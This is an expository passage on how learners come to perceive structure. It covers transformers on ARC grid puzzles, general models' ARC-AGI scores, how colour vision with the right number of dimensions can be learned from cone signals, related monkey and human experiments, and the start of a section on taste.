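The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In each puzzle, the solver sees two to four pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Here is a small puzzle of this kind, with R, B, G and Y for red, blue, green and yellow, # for grey and a dot for an empty cell:

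```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
R R B    # . .     R G B    . . #     R Y B    ? ? ?
B R R -> . # .     B R R -> . # .     Y B B -> ? ? ?
R B B    . . #     G B B    # . .     R R Y    ? ? ?
```

*Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an ARC puzzle in which the output is a grey diagonal. If the input has two colours, the diagonal runs from the top left to the bottom right. If it has three, the diagonal runs from the top right to the bottom left. The test input has three colours, so the second diagonal is correct. But the two examples also fit the rule "the diagonal starts at the top right if there is any green", which gives the opposite answer because the test input has no green. To solve the puzzle, a solver must find the number of colours a more natural basis for the rule than the presence of green.

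Chollet wanted to measure how well a solver learns, as opposed to how much it already knows. He therefore tried to limit the knowledge that the puzzles require to what he took to be innate in people or acquired very early, drawing on the theory of core knowledge in infants. He named four kinds of prior:

- objects hold together, persist, and affect each other by contact;
- agents pursue goals;
- small numbers can be counted and compared;
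- shapes have basic geometric properties, such as being symmetrical, or inside one another.

The puzzle above uses counting and geometry. Knowing a language or what a plum is should give no advantage.

### Cells in a line

Li and colleagues set aside the shortage of examples and asked whether a transformer could learn the rule of a single puzzle from plentiful data. For each of 400 puzzles, they used a program to generate a million pairs of grids and trained a separate small network. They treated each cell as a token and numbered the cells in reading order, much as Dosovitskiy and colleagues had numbered their patches. The networks solved 18% of the test grids overall, and almost none on many of the puzzles.

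Many of the wrong answers were the wrong size. In one, the network produced 19 cells where the answer had 20. Numbering had worked for photographs because they were all the same size, so a given number always meant the same place and the network could learn the layout. ARC grids vary in size. The fifth cell is in the middle of the second row if the grid is three columns wide, but at the start of that row if it is four columns wide. The network also received short grids as a list of cells with blanks added at the end, which doesn't record the grid's width, so twelve cells could be three rows of four or four rows of three.

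Li and colleagues made three changes to the way they presented the grids.

| Change | Failure that it repairs |
|---|---|
| Add blank cells around each grid to make a rectangle of fixed size, then list the cells | The same number stood for different places in different grids |
| Put a marker at the end of each row and along the true edges of the grid | The network often got the cells inside the grid right but not where the grid ended |
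| Give each cell a code made of sine waves, half of it for the column and half for the row | Nothing told the network which cells lay in the same column |

The first change made the network tend to fill the whole rectangle with colours, because its attention skipped the blanks. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by letting attention include the blanks. Removing the row and edge markers from the finished version lowered its score by 4.6 percentage points.

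With all three changes, the networks solved 66% of the test grids. The original networks therefore failed partly because their input lacked information. They received each grid as a list of cells without its width, and more lists of this kind would not have supplied it.

### Which cells belong together

About a tenth of the puzzles remained almost unsolved. Many of these involved holes, concave shapes or patterned rectangles within a larger grid. In one, the solver must find the largest rectangle in the input, which is made up of several colours and sits among other cells of the same colours. Li and colleagues looked at which cells the network attended to when it drew a green cell of the answer. The network did not distinguish the rectangle from its surroundings, and seemed to group cells by colour while giving too little weight to their position.

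The final system, ViTARC, has three further additions. The first multiplies the code for a cell's colour and the code for its position by learned weights, so that training can make position count for more. The second lowers each attention score by an amount that grows with the number of steps between the two cells, at one rate for cells above or to the left and another for cells below or to the right. The third uses an ordinary image-processing program to find the outlines of shapes, draw a box around each and number the boxes. A cell's position code then consists of its box number, column and row.

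ViTARC solved 75% of the test grids, and at least 95% on more than half of the puzzles. When Li and colleagues removed one addition at a time on 100 of the puzzles, the distance penalty mattered most and the box numbers least, even though the box numbers supply the objects in Chollet's list. Without the penalty, the network did worse than with none of the three additions. The boxes are sometimes wrong, and their numbers take up room in the code that had been used for rows and columns.

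These results apply to small, three-layer networks that saw each training example once. Li and colleagues accept that a transformer could in theory learn fine distinctions of position from simpler codes, given much longer training. The more serious limit is that they trained a separate network for each puzzle. The network that draws grey diagonals can do nothing else, and it needed a million examples to learn a rule that people get from two or three. The 75% therefore can't be compared with ordinary ARC scores, which measure performance on new puzzles.

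### One network for unseen puzzles

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, built a transformer called Vision ARC that does face new puzzles. It has 18 million parameters and learned only from ARC material: the 400 training puzzles and a thousand generated pairs of grids for each. The method has four steps:

1. Enlarge each grid by a whole number, place it at random on a canvas 64 cells square, and cut the canvas into patches of two by two.
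2. Train one network on all 400 puzzles, with a separate learned token to tell it which puzzle it is working on.
3. For a new puzzle, add a new token and continue training for about 70 seconds on its two to four examples, along with flipped, rotated and recoloured versions.
4. Solve the test grid in 510 random placements and sizes, and submit the two most common answers. The puzzle counts as solved if either is right.

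Flipping or rotating a puzzle can change its rule. If the shapes in a puzzle fall downwards, they fall sideways after a quarter turn. Hu and colleagues therefore treat each flipped or rotated version as a separate puzzle with its own token. Shifted and enlarged copies keep the same token, on the assumption that those changes do not affect the rule.

Vision ARC solved 54.5% of 400 unseen puzzles. Combined with a convolutional network, with each model trained four times on every new puzzle, it solved 60.4%, about the same as the 60.2% reported for the average person. The best people reach 98%. Two earlier small networks that also trained only on ARC had solved 40.3% and 44.6%.

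Hu and colleagues began with a stripped-down version and added one piece of built-in visual structure at a time.

| Version, each adding to the one above | Puzzles solved | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| One cell per token, positions numbered along a line | 26.8% | – |
| Separate codes for rows and columns | 43.0% | 16.2 |
| Patches of two by two | 45.4% | 2.4 |
| Random shifts | 48.3% | 2.9 |
| Random changes of scale | 54.5% | 6.2 |

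The size of each gain depends on the order in which the components are added. When the finished network's row and column codes were replaced with codes along a line, it still solved 51.0%, so the two-dimensional codes added only 3.5 points at that stage. Patches and random shifts probably supply much of the same information, since a patch already contains cells from two rows, and random shifts place the same pattern all over the canvas, which repeatedly shows the network which positions are neighbours.

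Patches also make it harder for the network to memorise the training puzzles. With one cell per token, there are only ten kinds of token, one for each colour, but a patch of four cells can have 10⁴ = 10,000 colour combinations. Changes of scale probably helped most among the last three steps because patches already give a transformer some of the benefit of shifts, while nothing in its architecture prepares it for changes of size.

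More built-in structure was not always better. Convolutional networks of similar sizes, which have the grid built in more firmly, solved at most 48.3%. Much of the knowledge came from training. When trained only on the examples in each new puzzle, the transformer solved 26.4%. Practice on 16 other puzzles raised this to 43.1%, on 80 to 49.6%, and on all 400 to 54.5%.

Some errors come from ambiguous puzzles. In one, blue lines run into red boxes and some of the boxes turn blue. The examples do not show whether a line must pass through a box or only touch it to turn it blue, and the network gave one answer for each reading.

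### Colour as a label

Vision ARC enlarges a grid by copying each cell. Photo software usually blends neighbouring colours, but Hu and colleagues point out that blending would make no sense here because ARC's colours do not correspond to real ones. They are ten labels, and the network starts with an arbitrary code for each. The fruit robot's camera puts orange between red and yellow, whereas in ARC any two colours are equally different, so none lies between two others.

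In Gärdenfors's terms, colour in ARC is a primitive without a quality space. His proposal that natural concepts are convex regions excludes no group of colours here, because every set is convex when no colour lies between two others. "Red or grey" is as good a group as "red or orange". This helps a designer, because swapping the colours of a puzzle gives another valid puzzle. The ten colours can be assigned in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and Vision ARC uses ten of these per puzzle. A swap usually changes the literal rule, so a grey diagonal might become a yellow one, but it preserves which cells match and which differ.

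### General models without a grid

Large language models usually receive an ARC grid as text, one row after another. In a grid 30 columns wide, the cell to the right is then about one symbol away, while the cell below is at least 30 away. Earlier work that Li and colleagues cite found that this affects performance. Language models did much worse on puzzles about horizontal movement after the experimenters turned the grids by 90 degrees.

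General models have nevertheless overtaken the small networks. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports in *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 89.0% of the puzzles on the original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, at two cents per puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, the same model scored 61.4% at four cents per puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had listed 37.6% as the best score on that set for a commercial model, at $2.20 per puzzle.

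ARC Prize also runs competitions in which the programs work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the December 2026 results the best entry solved 91.25% and four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an open general-purpose language model, which writes programs to transform the grids and tests them.

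Several people have continued to work without a general model. ARC Prize gave an award to CompressARC, which trains a network on a single puzzle and uses no outside data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer with built-in codes for three coordinates, because each input contains two flat grids. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network, which searches for a short rule using hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge.

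| System | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | The one puzzle it is solving | 20–34% | about 4% |
| Case and Danger's program | No training; hand-written patterns | – | 13.3% |
| Vakde's transformer | ARC puzzles | 44% | 7% |
| Vision ARC, combined version | ARC puzzles and generated examples | 60.4% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Very large general data | 89.0% | 61.4% |
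| Frieder's entry | Very large general data, then further training | – | 87.2% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some not, so small differences mean little. The gap between the small systems and the general models is much wider on the harder benchmark, though it may be narrowing. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter network, trained from scratch, that solved 35.69% of ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard puzzles in 2026.

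### What pretraining may have supplied

Nobody has isolated what general models learn in training that they use in place of Chollet's priors, but there are some likely candidates. Text contains many tables, matrices and board games, and learning rows and columns would help a model predict them. A grid written as text also usually has a mark at the end of each row, which serves the same purpose as Li and colleagues' row markers. Hu and colleagues suggest that language models pick up general common sense from the internet, and this would include concepts such as symmetry, counting and falling.

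Programming is probably just as important. In an ordinary programming language, a program can refer to the cell below another by adding one to the row number, and standard commands flip or rotate a whole grid. A model that writes programs, as in Frieder's entry, can rely on the language to handle the two-dimensional layout. Before language models became common, the best ARC solvers searched through programs written in languages designed for the puzzles, and reached up to 30% on the private test. General models instead use languages they have learned, which programmers built for other purposes.

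ARC's convention for which number stands for which colour is arbitrary. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, notes that models used the correct convention without being told it, so they must have learned it from ARC material or descriptions of it. A general model's score is therefore weak evidence of what a learner could do with only Chollet's priors and a few examples.

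ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, makes it harder to rely on familiar material by using unfamiliar games with no instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each turn the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 numbered colours and a list of legal actions. The player has to work out which cells form objects, what the actions do and what the goal is. The score compares how many actions the player takes with how many people need on their first attempt. The best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July.

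The scores then rose quickly, mainly because of better models and better memory. In the standard test, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. An alternative setup also preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of these two changes on GPT-5.6. The September scores below are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores are from Faisal.

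| Model | Standard test | With earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The improvement here came from having a place to keep earlier thoughts, which is a general tool and not specific to grids. Zeng and colleagues got a similar result by having models write each game's mechanism as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and plan with it. Their setup scored 99% on the public games without changing the models' weights.

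ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of the games as logical rules, in a compact shorthand of its own, and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, which he had long argued AI needed. The result supports his view that such models are useful, but it is weaker evidence that designers have to build them in, because Astra may have learned to make them during training. Marcus also complains that little is known about how the system works.

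## Colour: a model that finds out how many colours its eye can see

In ARC, every cell comes with its colour as a label, and the fruit robot's camera gives three numbers for each pixel, always in the same order. An eye supplies less than either. Daylight vision starts with cones, light-sensitive cells in the retina, and each cone signals only one number, which reflects how strongly light excites it. Most people have three types of cone, with different pigments. L cones respond best to long wavelengths of about 560 nanometres, M cones to medium ones of about 530, and S cones to short ones of about 420, but each type responds to a wide range of wavelengths around its peak.

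A single cone therefore cannot tell colours apart. As *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision* (2019) explains, almost any combination of wavelength and intensity could have produced its signal. Suppose an M cone responds half as strongly to orange light as to green. A reading of 50 might come from 50 units of green light or 100 units of orange. A neighbouring L cone that responds to both at 80% strength would read 40 in the first case and 80 in the second, so comparing the two readings distinguishes green from orange.

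The comparison only works if the brain can tell the two types of cone apart, but a cone's signal doesn't identify its type. Benson, Manning and Brainard (2014), in *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images*, point out that L and M cones became distinct only about 35 million years ago, in Old World monkeys. Biologists know of no difference between them except the pigment, so no known chemical marker could guide the wiring behind them. The two types also lie in an irregular pattern, and some people have only one of them. The brain's problem is like interpreting images from a camera with an unlabelled colour filter in front of each pixel, without knowing how many kinds of filter there are.

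### Sorting cones by their correlations

Benson and colleagues tested whether the signals contain enough information to sort the cones. Their algorithm receives no labels and works in four steps:

1. Simulate a patch of 400 cones, of which 47% are L, 47% M and 6% S. Show it 2 million small patches from photographs that record the whole spectrum of light at each pixel. As in a real eye, each cone's neighbours reduce its signal, whatever their type.
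2. Compute the correlation between the signals of every pair of cones, which gives a table of 400 by 400 numbers. Correlation falls with distance. At any given distance, it is on average higher for two cones of the same type.
3. Treat the negative logarithm of each correlation as a distance, and place the cones in a three-dimensional space so that the order of the distances, from shortest to longest, comes out as nearly right as possible.
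4. Two of the dimensions now correspond to a cone's position on the retina and the third to the wavelength it responds to best. Divide the cones into types along the third.

Le Roux and colleagues had recovered the layout of shuffled pixels from similar distances, but the extra dimension is new. Suppose each step along a row of cones multiplies the correlation by 0.9, and a difference in type multiplies it by 0.95. If three neighbouring cones are all M, their correlations are 0.9, 0.9 and, for the two at the ends, 0.81. The distances are 0.105, 0.105 and 0.211, so the cones lie on a straight line. If the middle cone is L, the correlations are 0.855, 0.855 and 0.81, and the distances are 0.157, 0.157 and 0.211. The two short distances now add up to much more than the long one, so the middle cone must stick out sideways by about 0.12. Differences in type push cones out the same way across the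 whole patch.

The algorithm needs more than one cone's correlations with its neighbours, because Benson and colleagues found that the correlations of matching and non-matching neighbours overlap too much to label each neighbour "same" or "different" reliably. The whole table contains enough information to do so. For the patch described above, the algorithm classified every L and M cone correctly. It could also tell which group was L and which was M, because the S cones stand well apart from the others and are nearer to the M cones than to the L cones. In an eye without S cones, separating the two groups took 4.5 million image patches and some alignment by hand, and the choice of which group to call L and which M was arbitrary.

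Accuracy fell when either cone type greatly outnumbered the other and when the two pigments were nearly alike. Among people with normal colour vision, the ratio of L to M cones can reach about 16 to 1, and the algorithm already performed poorly near that extreme. Benson and colleagues scored L and M cones separately and averaged the results, so an algorithm that recognised all 354 L cones but only 1 of 22 M cones scored 52%. When the M pigment's peak was at 555 nanometres, less than 4 nanometres from the L peak, the algorithm usually merged the two types.

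The algorithm had so far assumed that both types were present. Benson and colleagues then had it estimate the number by testing whether one, two or three overlapping clusters fitted the cones' positions along the third dimension, and choosing the smallest number that the data did not rule out. It found one type besides S in a red-green colour-blind eye and two in a typical one. Some women have genes for a fourth pigment. In a simulated eye with an extra cone type peaking at 545 nanometres, the algorithm found all three long- and medium-wavelength types, and correctly classified all the L and M cones and 84% of the extra ones.

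These results show that ordinary scenes contain the information, but the algorithm relied heavily on its designers' choices to extract it. They chose a space with three dimensions, specified how to find the S cones, and assumed a shape for each cluster. They also note that a brain need not label its cones explicitly.

### Predicting the next signal

Being able to sort cones is not enough to see in colour. *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision* (Kotani and Ng, 2024) simulates an eye and a simple visual cortex to test whether colour vision would develop if the cortex learned only from the optic nerve's signals.

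The simulated eye has 65,536 cones, about 63% of them L, 32% M and 5% S. They are densest at the centre of the retina, so the optic nerve carries a distorted image, as if through a fish-eye lens. Neighbouring cones inhibit each other, which removes most of the picture except its edges. The eye then converts the result into spikes, the brief electrical pulses that nerve cells send. It looks at photographs of everyday scenes, each recorded in 31 wavelength bands, and drifts slightly all the time, as real eyes do even when a person stares at one spot.

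The cortex averages the spikes over a short time to get a signal O_t, and then tries to predict the signal a moment later:

1. **Decode.** A function Φ turns O_t into an internal picture in which each point has a list of N numbers. N is larger than the number of colour dimensions anyone expects.
2. **Shift.** A function Ω slides this picture by the distance the eye has moved.
3. **Re-encode.** A function Ψ turns the shifted picture back into the signal that the optic nerve should send next.
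4. **Compare.** The cortex measures the difference between the predicted and actual signals, and adjusts itself to reduce it.

The prediction error is

E = ‖O_{t+dt} − Ψ(Ω(Φ(O_t)))‖²,

the squared difference between the two signals, added up over the whole optic nerve. To reduce it, the cortex has to undo what the eye does to a scene and then do it again. It has three stores of adjustable numbers for this purpose, which start out as guesses.

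| Store | What it describes | Use in decoding | Use in re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | How strongly neighbouring cones inhibit each other | Removes the inhibition | Puts it back |
| C | The type of each cone, as a list of N numbers | Turns one reading into a colour | Turns a colour into one reading |
| P | The position of each cone in the visual field | Straightens the picture | Distorts it again |

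A small example suggests why this produces colours. If we ignore inhibition and distortion, a berry might give a reading of 80 in L cones and 40 in M cones, and a leaf 50 in L cones and 60 in M cones. Suppose the eye drifts and a piece of the berry moves from an L cone to an M cone. A cortex that treats all cones alike predicts 80, but the signal is 40. Halving the prediction would fix this case but make the leaf worse, since its reading rises from 50 to 60. No fixed conversion works for both, so to predict well, the cortex has to keep two numbers for each point of the scene and use the one for the type of cone that point now falls on.

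The store C lets the model do this. If the list for an L cone is (1, 0) and the list for an M cone is (0, 1), decoding turns an L cone's reading of 80 into (80, 0). A small convolutional network then fills in the missing 40 from nearby M cones, giving (80, 40), much as software in a digital camera fills in two of the three colours at each pixel. Re-encoding multiplies each of these numbers by the matching number in the list for the cone the point falls on next, then adds the products. If that is an M cone, the result is 80 × 0 + 40 × 1 = 40, the correct reading.

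The same arithmetic limits how many dimensions can affect the prediction. Re-encoding uses the internal picture only through the lists in C. An eye with two types of cone needs only two different lists, so only two independent combinations of the N numbers at each point affect the prediction, however large N is.

### Counting the dimensions of colour

An animal with three types of cone may not have three-dimensional colour vision, since its brain may not use all the information. For this reason, which they take from a review of animal vision, Kotani and Ng measured their model with a colour-matching test used on people, which goes back to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell.

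The observer sees a patch of test light and a patch made by mixing a few fixed lights, called primaries, and adjusts the mixture until the patches look the same. If no mixture works, the observer may add some of a primary to the test light instead, which counts as a negative amount of that primary. The dimension of an observer's colour vision is the smallest number of primaries that can match any test light. It is three for most people and two for people with red-green colour blindness.

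Kotani and Ng simulated thousands of such matches. They showed the model 100 test wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres, on randomly chosen parts of its retina, and measured the difference between the internal pictures of the two patches. The same colour in two places never produced identical internal pictures, so they counted a match as successful if the difference was at most one and a half times this unavoidable error. They started with one primary, tried many random wavelengths for it, and added another primary if all of them failed.

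The model's colour vision had as many dimensions as its eye had types of cone, from one to four. With a typical eye, the model's cortex developed one dimension after 700 learning steps, two after 1,200 and three much later. Changing the proportions of L, M and S cones, or the random starting values, did not change the final number. When the model was given the same three primaries as human volunteers in a 1955 study, it needed nearly the same amounts of each as they did to match every wavelength.

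A second tool converts the internal colours into ordinary images for people to look at. It fits the best linear conversion to known photographs, separately from the cortex's own learning. The resulting pictures contained mostly yellows and blues for eyes without L or without M cones, and mostly teals and pinks for eyes without S cones. Studies of colour-blind people had led vision scientists to expect these colours.

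### What the simulated cortex started with

The learner had no information about how many types of cone the eye had, which type each cone was, or exactly where each cone pointed. It could also estimate the eye's movements from successive signals. Better estimates of cone positions improved the estimates of movement, and vice versa.

The model did have a lot of structure, though. Its signals were arranged as an image, so neighbouring inputs came from neighbouring cones. The robot with the badly wired camera had to discover which inputs were neighbours. Kotani and Ng also gave the model separate stores for position, type and inhibition, and arranged its steps in the reverse order of those in the eye. The convolutional network that fills in colours has a built-in preference for local patterns. The shift in the second step assumes that when the eye moves, a flat picture slides across the retina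 without changing, but real scenes have depth and things in them move.

To find out which parts matter, Kotani and Ng tested three reduced versions on the eye with three cone types.

| Version | Colour dimensions |
|---|---|
| Full model | 3 |
| No learning; the raw optic nerve signal serves as the internal picture | Could not be tested by matching |
| No learning; the eye sends plain cone readings, without distortion or inhibition | 1 |
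| Full model without the network that fills in missing colours | 1 |

In the version that used the raw signal, the same colour in two places produced internal pictures that differed by more than the strength of the pictures, so there was nothing stable to match. The results are good evidence that three types of cone are not enough without some processing behind them, but weaker evidence about how much of that processing must be built in. For example, none of the reduced versions merges the separate stores or drops the assumption that eye movements slide the picture. Those parts keep colour separate from place, and in the earlier example of the dot's position and hue, no learner could make that separation from unordered pictures.

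Kotani and Ng describe the model as an existence proof, which is fair. It shows that colour vision with the right number of dimensions can come from prediction, though the brain may get it another way.

### Giving colour-blind monkeys a third pigment

One animal experiment comes close to testing whether the brain can use a new type of cone. Male squirrel monkeys have only S cones and one longer-wavelength type, and are red-green colour-blind from birth. In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates* (2009), Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues injected the eyes of two adult males with a harmless virus that carried the gene for the human L pigment. An estimated 15% to 36% of the M cones began to make the new pigment alongside their own.

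Many scientists expected this to have no effect on colour vision. In classic experiments, animals that had one eye closed early in life never regained normal sight in that eye, which suggested that the brain cannot learn to use an input that was missing during development.

The monkeys got juice for touching a patch of coloured dots that appeared among grey dots in one of three places on a screen. The dots varied in size and brightness, so the monkeys could not find the patch by brightness alone. For more than a year before treatment, the two monkeys found blue and yellow patches easily but always failed on a blue-green and a red-violet, which look grey to an animal with their cones. About 20 weeks after the injections, they began to find these too. They needed stronger colours than a female with normal colour vision, but the improvement lasted for more than two years. Three other monkeys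 had received a version of the virus that failed to produce enough pigment. Their eyes showed no reliable change in sensitivity, and the one that Mancuso and colleagues tested for colour vision had not improved a year later.

The new pigment might have made the cones more sensitive to red light without adding a dimension to the monkeys' colour vision. The monkeys would then still confuse some colour with grey, but a different one from before. Mancuso and colleagues therefore tested further hues, including all those that an animal with any blend of the two pigments might confuse with grey, and the monkeys could see them all.

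Peli (2020), in *Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision*, argues that the results still do not prove that the monkeys gained three-dimensional colour vision. He takes up an objection by the vision scientists Frans Cornelissen and Eli Brenner that a monkey could find red and green discs on grey without telling red from green. The altered cones might respond differently from their neighbours to either colour, even if the brain still treated them all as M cones. Cornelissen and Brenner's simulations indicated that a new pigment alone would not let the monkeys distinguish the discs, and Peli writes that nobody had tested whether they could.

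Mancuso and colleagues report a test of this kind, in which the treated monkeys found the blue-green patch against a red-violet background instead of a grey one. But Peli also argues that if only part of the retina has the new pigment, a monkey could compare how a patch looks from the treated and untreated parts. In the same way, a colour-blind driver with a strip of red filter along the top of his glasses can tell a red traffic light from a green one, because the green one goes dark when he tilts his head, yet his colour vision is no better than before. This comparison would have been awkward for the monkeys, since in one of them the area with the strongest response covered about the central 80 degrees of the retina, but the experiment did not rule it out.

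Researchers also disagree about whether the brain learned anything. Mancuso and colleagues think it did not, because the improvement came just when the pigment became plentiful. They suggest that the existing circuit comparing S cones with M cones was enough, because it made two kinds of comparison once some M cones had changed. Kotani and Ng, by contrast, trained a model with S and M cones only, then converted about 60% of the M cones into L cones. Its colours stayed blue and yellow at first, and became three-dimensional only after further learning. The same happened when the altered cones contained both pigments, either in equal amounts or in amounts that varied from cone to cone.

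The timing in the monkeys does not show which of these accounts is right. In an earlier study of the same species, signs of gene activity first appeared about 9 weeks after injection and continued to increase for 24 weeks, so a few weeks of learning could have gone unnoticed. According to the review *Plasticity in perception* (2020), it is uncertain how much the monkeys used existing pathways and how much their brains recalibrated. In people, *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* (2022) reports on four treated children aged 10 to 15 who had been completely colour-blind because their cones did not work. After treatment, two of them showed strong evidence of new cone signals in the visual cortex. An older brain can evidently receive signals from cones that have not worked since birth, but this alone does not show how many dimensions of colour it derives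 from them.

### A colour that no ordinary light produces

Researchers can now stimulate single cones in a living person's eye and ask what the person sees. Schmidt, Boehm and colleagues (2018), in *The spectral identity of foveal cones is preserved in hue perception*, aimed half-second flashes of green light at one cone at a time, using a system that corrects for the eye's movements and optical flaws. Three volunteers rated each flash for brightness and for how much red, green, blue, yellow and white it contained. The cone's type predicted the hue they reported, while the flash's intensity mostly affected brightness. In earlier experiments by the same group, flashes on L cones tended to look red, and flashes on M cones tended to look green or blue depending on the background.

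One cone's reading contains no information about wavelength, so the difference in hue must come from how the brain treats signals from that particular cone. The adult brain therefore distinguishes L from M cones, as Benson and colleagues' algorithm does, although the experiment cannot show whether the brain learned to do so. The experiment had only three volunteers, two of whom were among the researchers.

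Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, used the same approach on about a thousand cones at once, aiming to produce a signal that never occurs in ordinary life. Every wavelength that excites M cones also excites L or S cones, so ordinary light cannot excite M cones alone. The researchers first mapped the types of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a small area of each volunteer's retina. They then tracked the eye's movements and delivered about 100,000 tiny pulses of laser light a second, aimed only at the M cones.

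The volunteers saw a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen before, which Fong and colleagues named "olo". To check that olo lay outside the normal range, the researchers asked volunteers to match it with light of a single wavelength, the most saturated kind of light. The volunteers could match the two only after adding white light to olo to make it paler. When the researchers deliberately aimed the pulses two cones off target, the volunteers saw the ordinary colour of the laser. Volunteers could also recognise the orientation of a red line on an olo background, but could only guess when the pulses missed.

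Five volunteers made 222 colour matches. According to the model that best fits them, only about a third of the light absorbed by cones went into the cones that Fong and colleagues had targeted. The volunteers therefore saw a colour only part of the way from a natural blue-green to the one that M cones alone would produce.

Olo is a new colour that adds no new dimension to colour vision. Like any other colour, it is a point in a space whose three axes are the excitations of the L, M and S cones, but no natural light can produce its combination of excitations. People described it in familiar terms, as teal or "green, a little blue". The brain's mapping from cone signals to colours therefore extends at least some distance beyond any signals it could have learned from.

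### What the receptors fix and what can be learned behind them

Learning cannot overcome the limit that the cones set on colour vision. The photographs in Kotani and Ng's simulation record light in 31 bands of wavelength. An L cone's reading is a weighted sum of these 31 numbers, and the M and S cones' readings are sums with different weights. A scene can therefore change in 31 − 3 = 28 independent ways without affecting any cone, and lights that differ only in these ways look identical to the eye. Mixing two existing pigments in one cone adds no further dimension, because that cone's reading is a mixture of readings the eye already has. This is why the partly converted cones in the simulated monkey led to only three dimensions.

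Below this limit, the surroundings affect how many dimensions a learner finds. Kotani and Ng gave an eye with L, M and S cones a fourth type. With a pigment found in pigeons, which peaks at 506 nanometres, ordinary photographs were enough for colour vision to become four-dimensional. They were not enough with a pigment that some women have, which peaks at 545 nanometres. This peak is halfway between those of the M and L cones, so the new cone's reading can nearly be predicted from theirs. Colour vision became four-dimensional with this pigment only after they added artificial patches in which the readings of the four cone types could vary freely. This may be one reason why so few women with four types of cone seem to have four-dimensional colour vision.

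Benson and colleagues had found enough information in natural photographs to identify most cones of this fourth type. The two results are compatible if ordinary scenes contain enough evidence to tell the cones apart but too few colours that differ only in the fourth direction. Either way, a designer who wants a machine to learn colour has to consider what it will look at, as well as its sensors. An experiment with young monkeys supports this. Those raised in light that was always one of four pure wavelengths later had trouble distinguishing colours, although their cones were normal. Benson and colleagues' algorithm did not reproduce this effect, since it still classified every cone correctly after a simulated upbringing of the same kind.

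The number of colour dimensions and the type of each cone therefore do not have to be built in. An engineer could in principle make a camera with a random, unrecorded arrangement of colour filters and let it calibrate itself, and Kotani and Ng suggest that such sensors might not need today's precise manufacturing. The designer would still have to provide a sensor with more than one kind of filter, a separation between where things are and what they look like, and the assumption that a scene stays the same while the camera moves.

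## Taste: telling flavours apart and finding them good or bad

The fruit robot's probe returns one number for sugar and one for acid. These are enough to tell a sweet plum from a sour one, but they don't make sweet better than sour. An engineer who wants sweet plums in the crate has to add that preference. An animal's sense of taste provides both a taste's identity, which is the flavour it is, and its valence, which is whether the animal treats it as good or bad.

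Mammals detect five basic tastes: sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami, the savoury taste of meat and aged cheese. Each has its own type of receptor cell on the tongue and palate. These receptors limit which flavours an animal can tell apart, much as cones in the eye limit which colours it can distinguish. This does not establish whether animals are also innately attracted to sweetness.

### Locke's pineapple

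In the *Essay*, Locke challenges the reader to imagine a taste that has never affected the palate. Anyone who can do it, he says, may as well conclude that a blind man has ideas of colours. Later he argues that no words can convey the taste of pineapple, a rare luxury in seventeenth-century England, to somebody who has not eaten one. But a person who hears that it resembles familiar tastes can imagine it as closely as the resemblance allows.

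Locke therefore thought that people can learn a taste itself only through the senses, but can learn from words which tastes are alike. Researchers have now built machines that have taste sensors but no language, as well as machines that process language but cannot taste.

### An electronic tongue

*Robust chemical analysis with graphene chemosensors and machine learning* (Pannone, Raj and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of tiny transistors made with graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. When a liquid touches a transistor, the ions in the liquid change the current through it. Makers of such sensors often coat each one with a substance that reacts to a single chemical, but these had no coating, so none detected salt or acid in particular. Each liquid produced its own pattern of electrical changes, and a neural network learned to sort the patterns. According to Nanowerk's *Graphene-based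 electronic tongue detects liquid differences, spoilage, and food safety*, the device could tell apart milk with different amounts of added water, types of soda and blends of coffee, and could recognise fruit juice that was going off.

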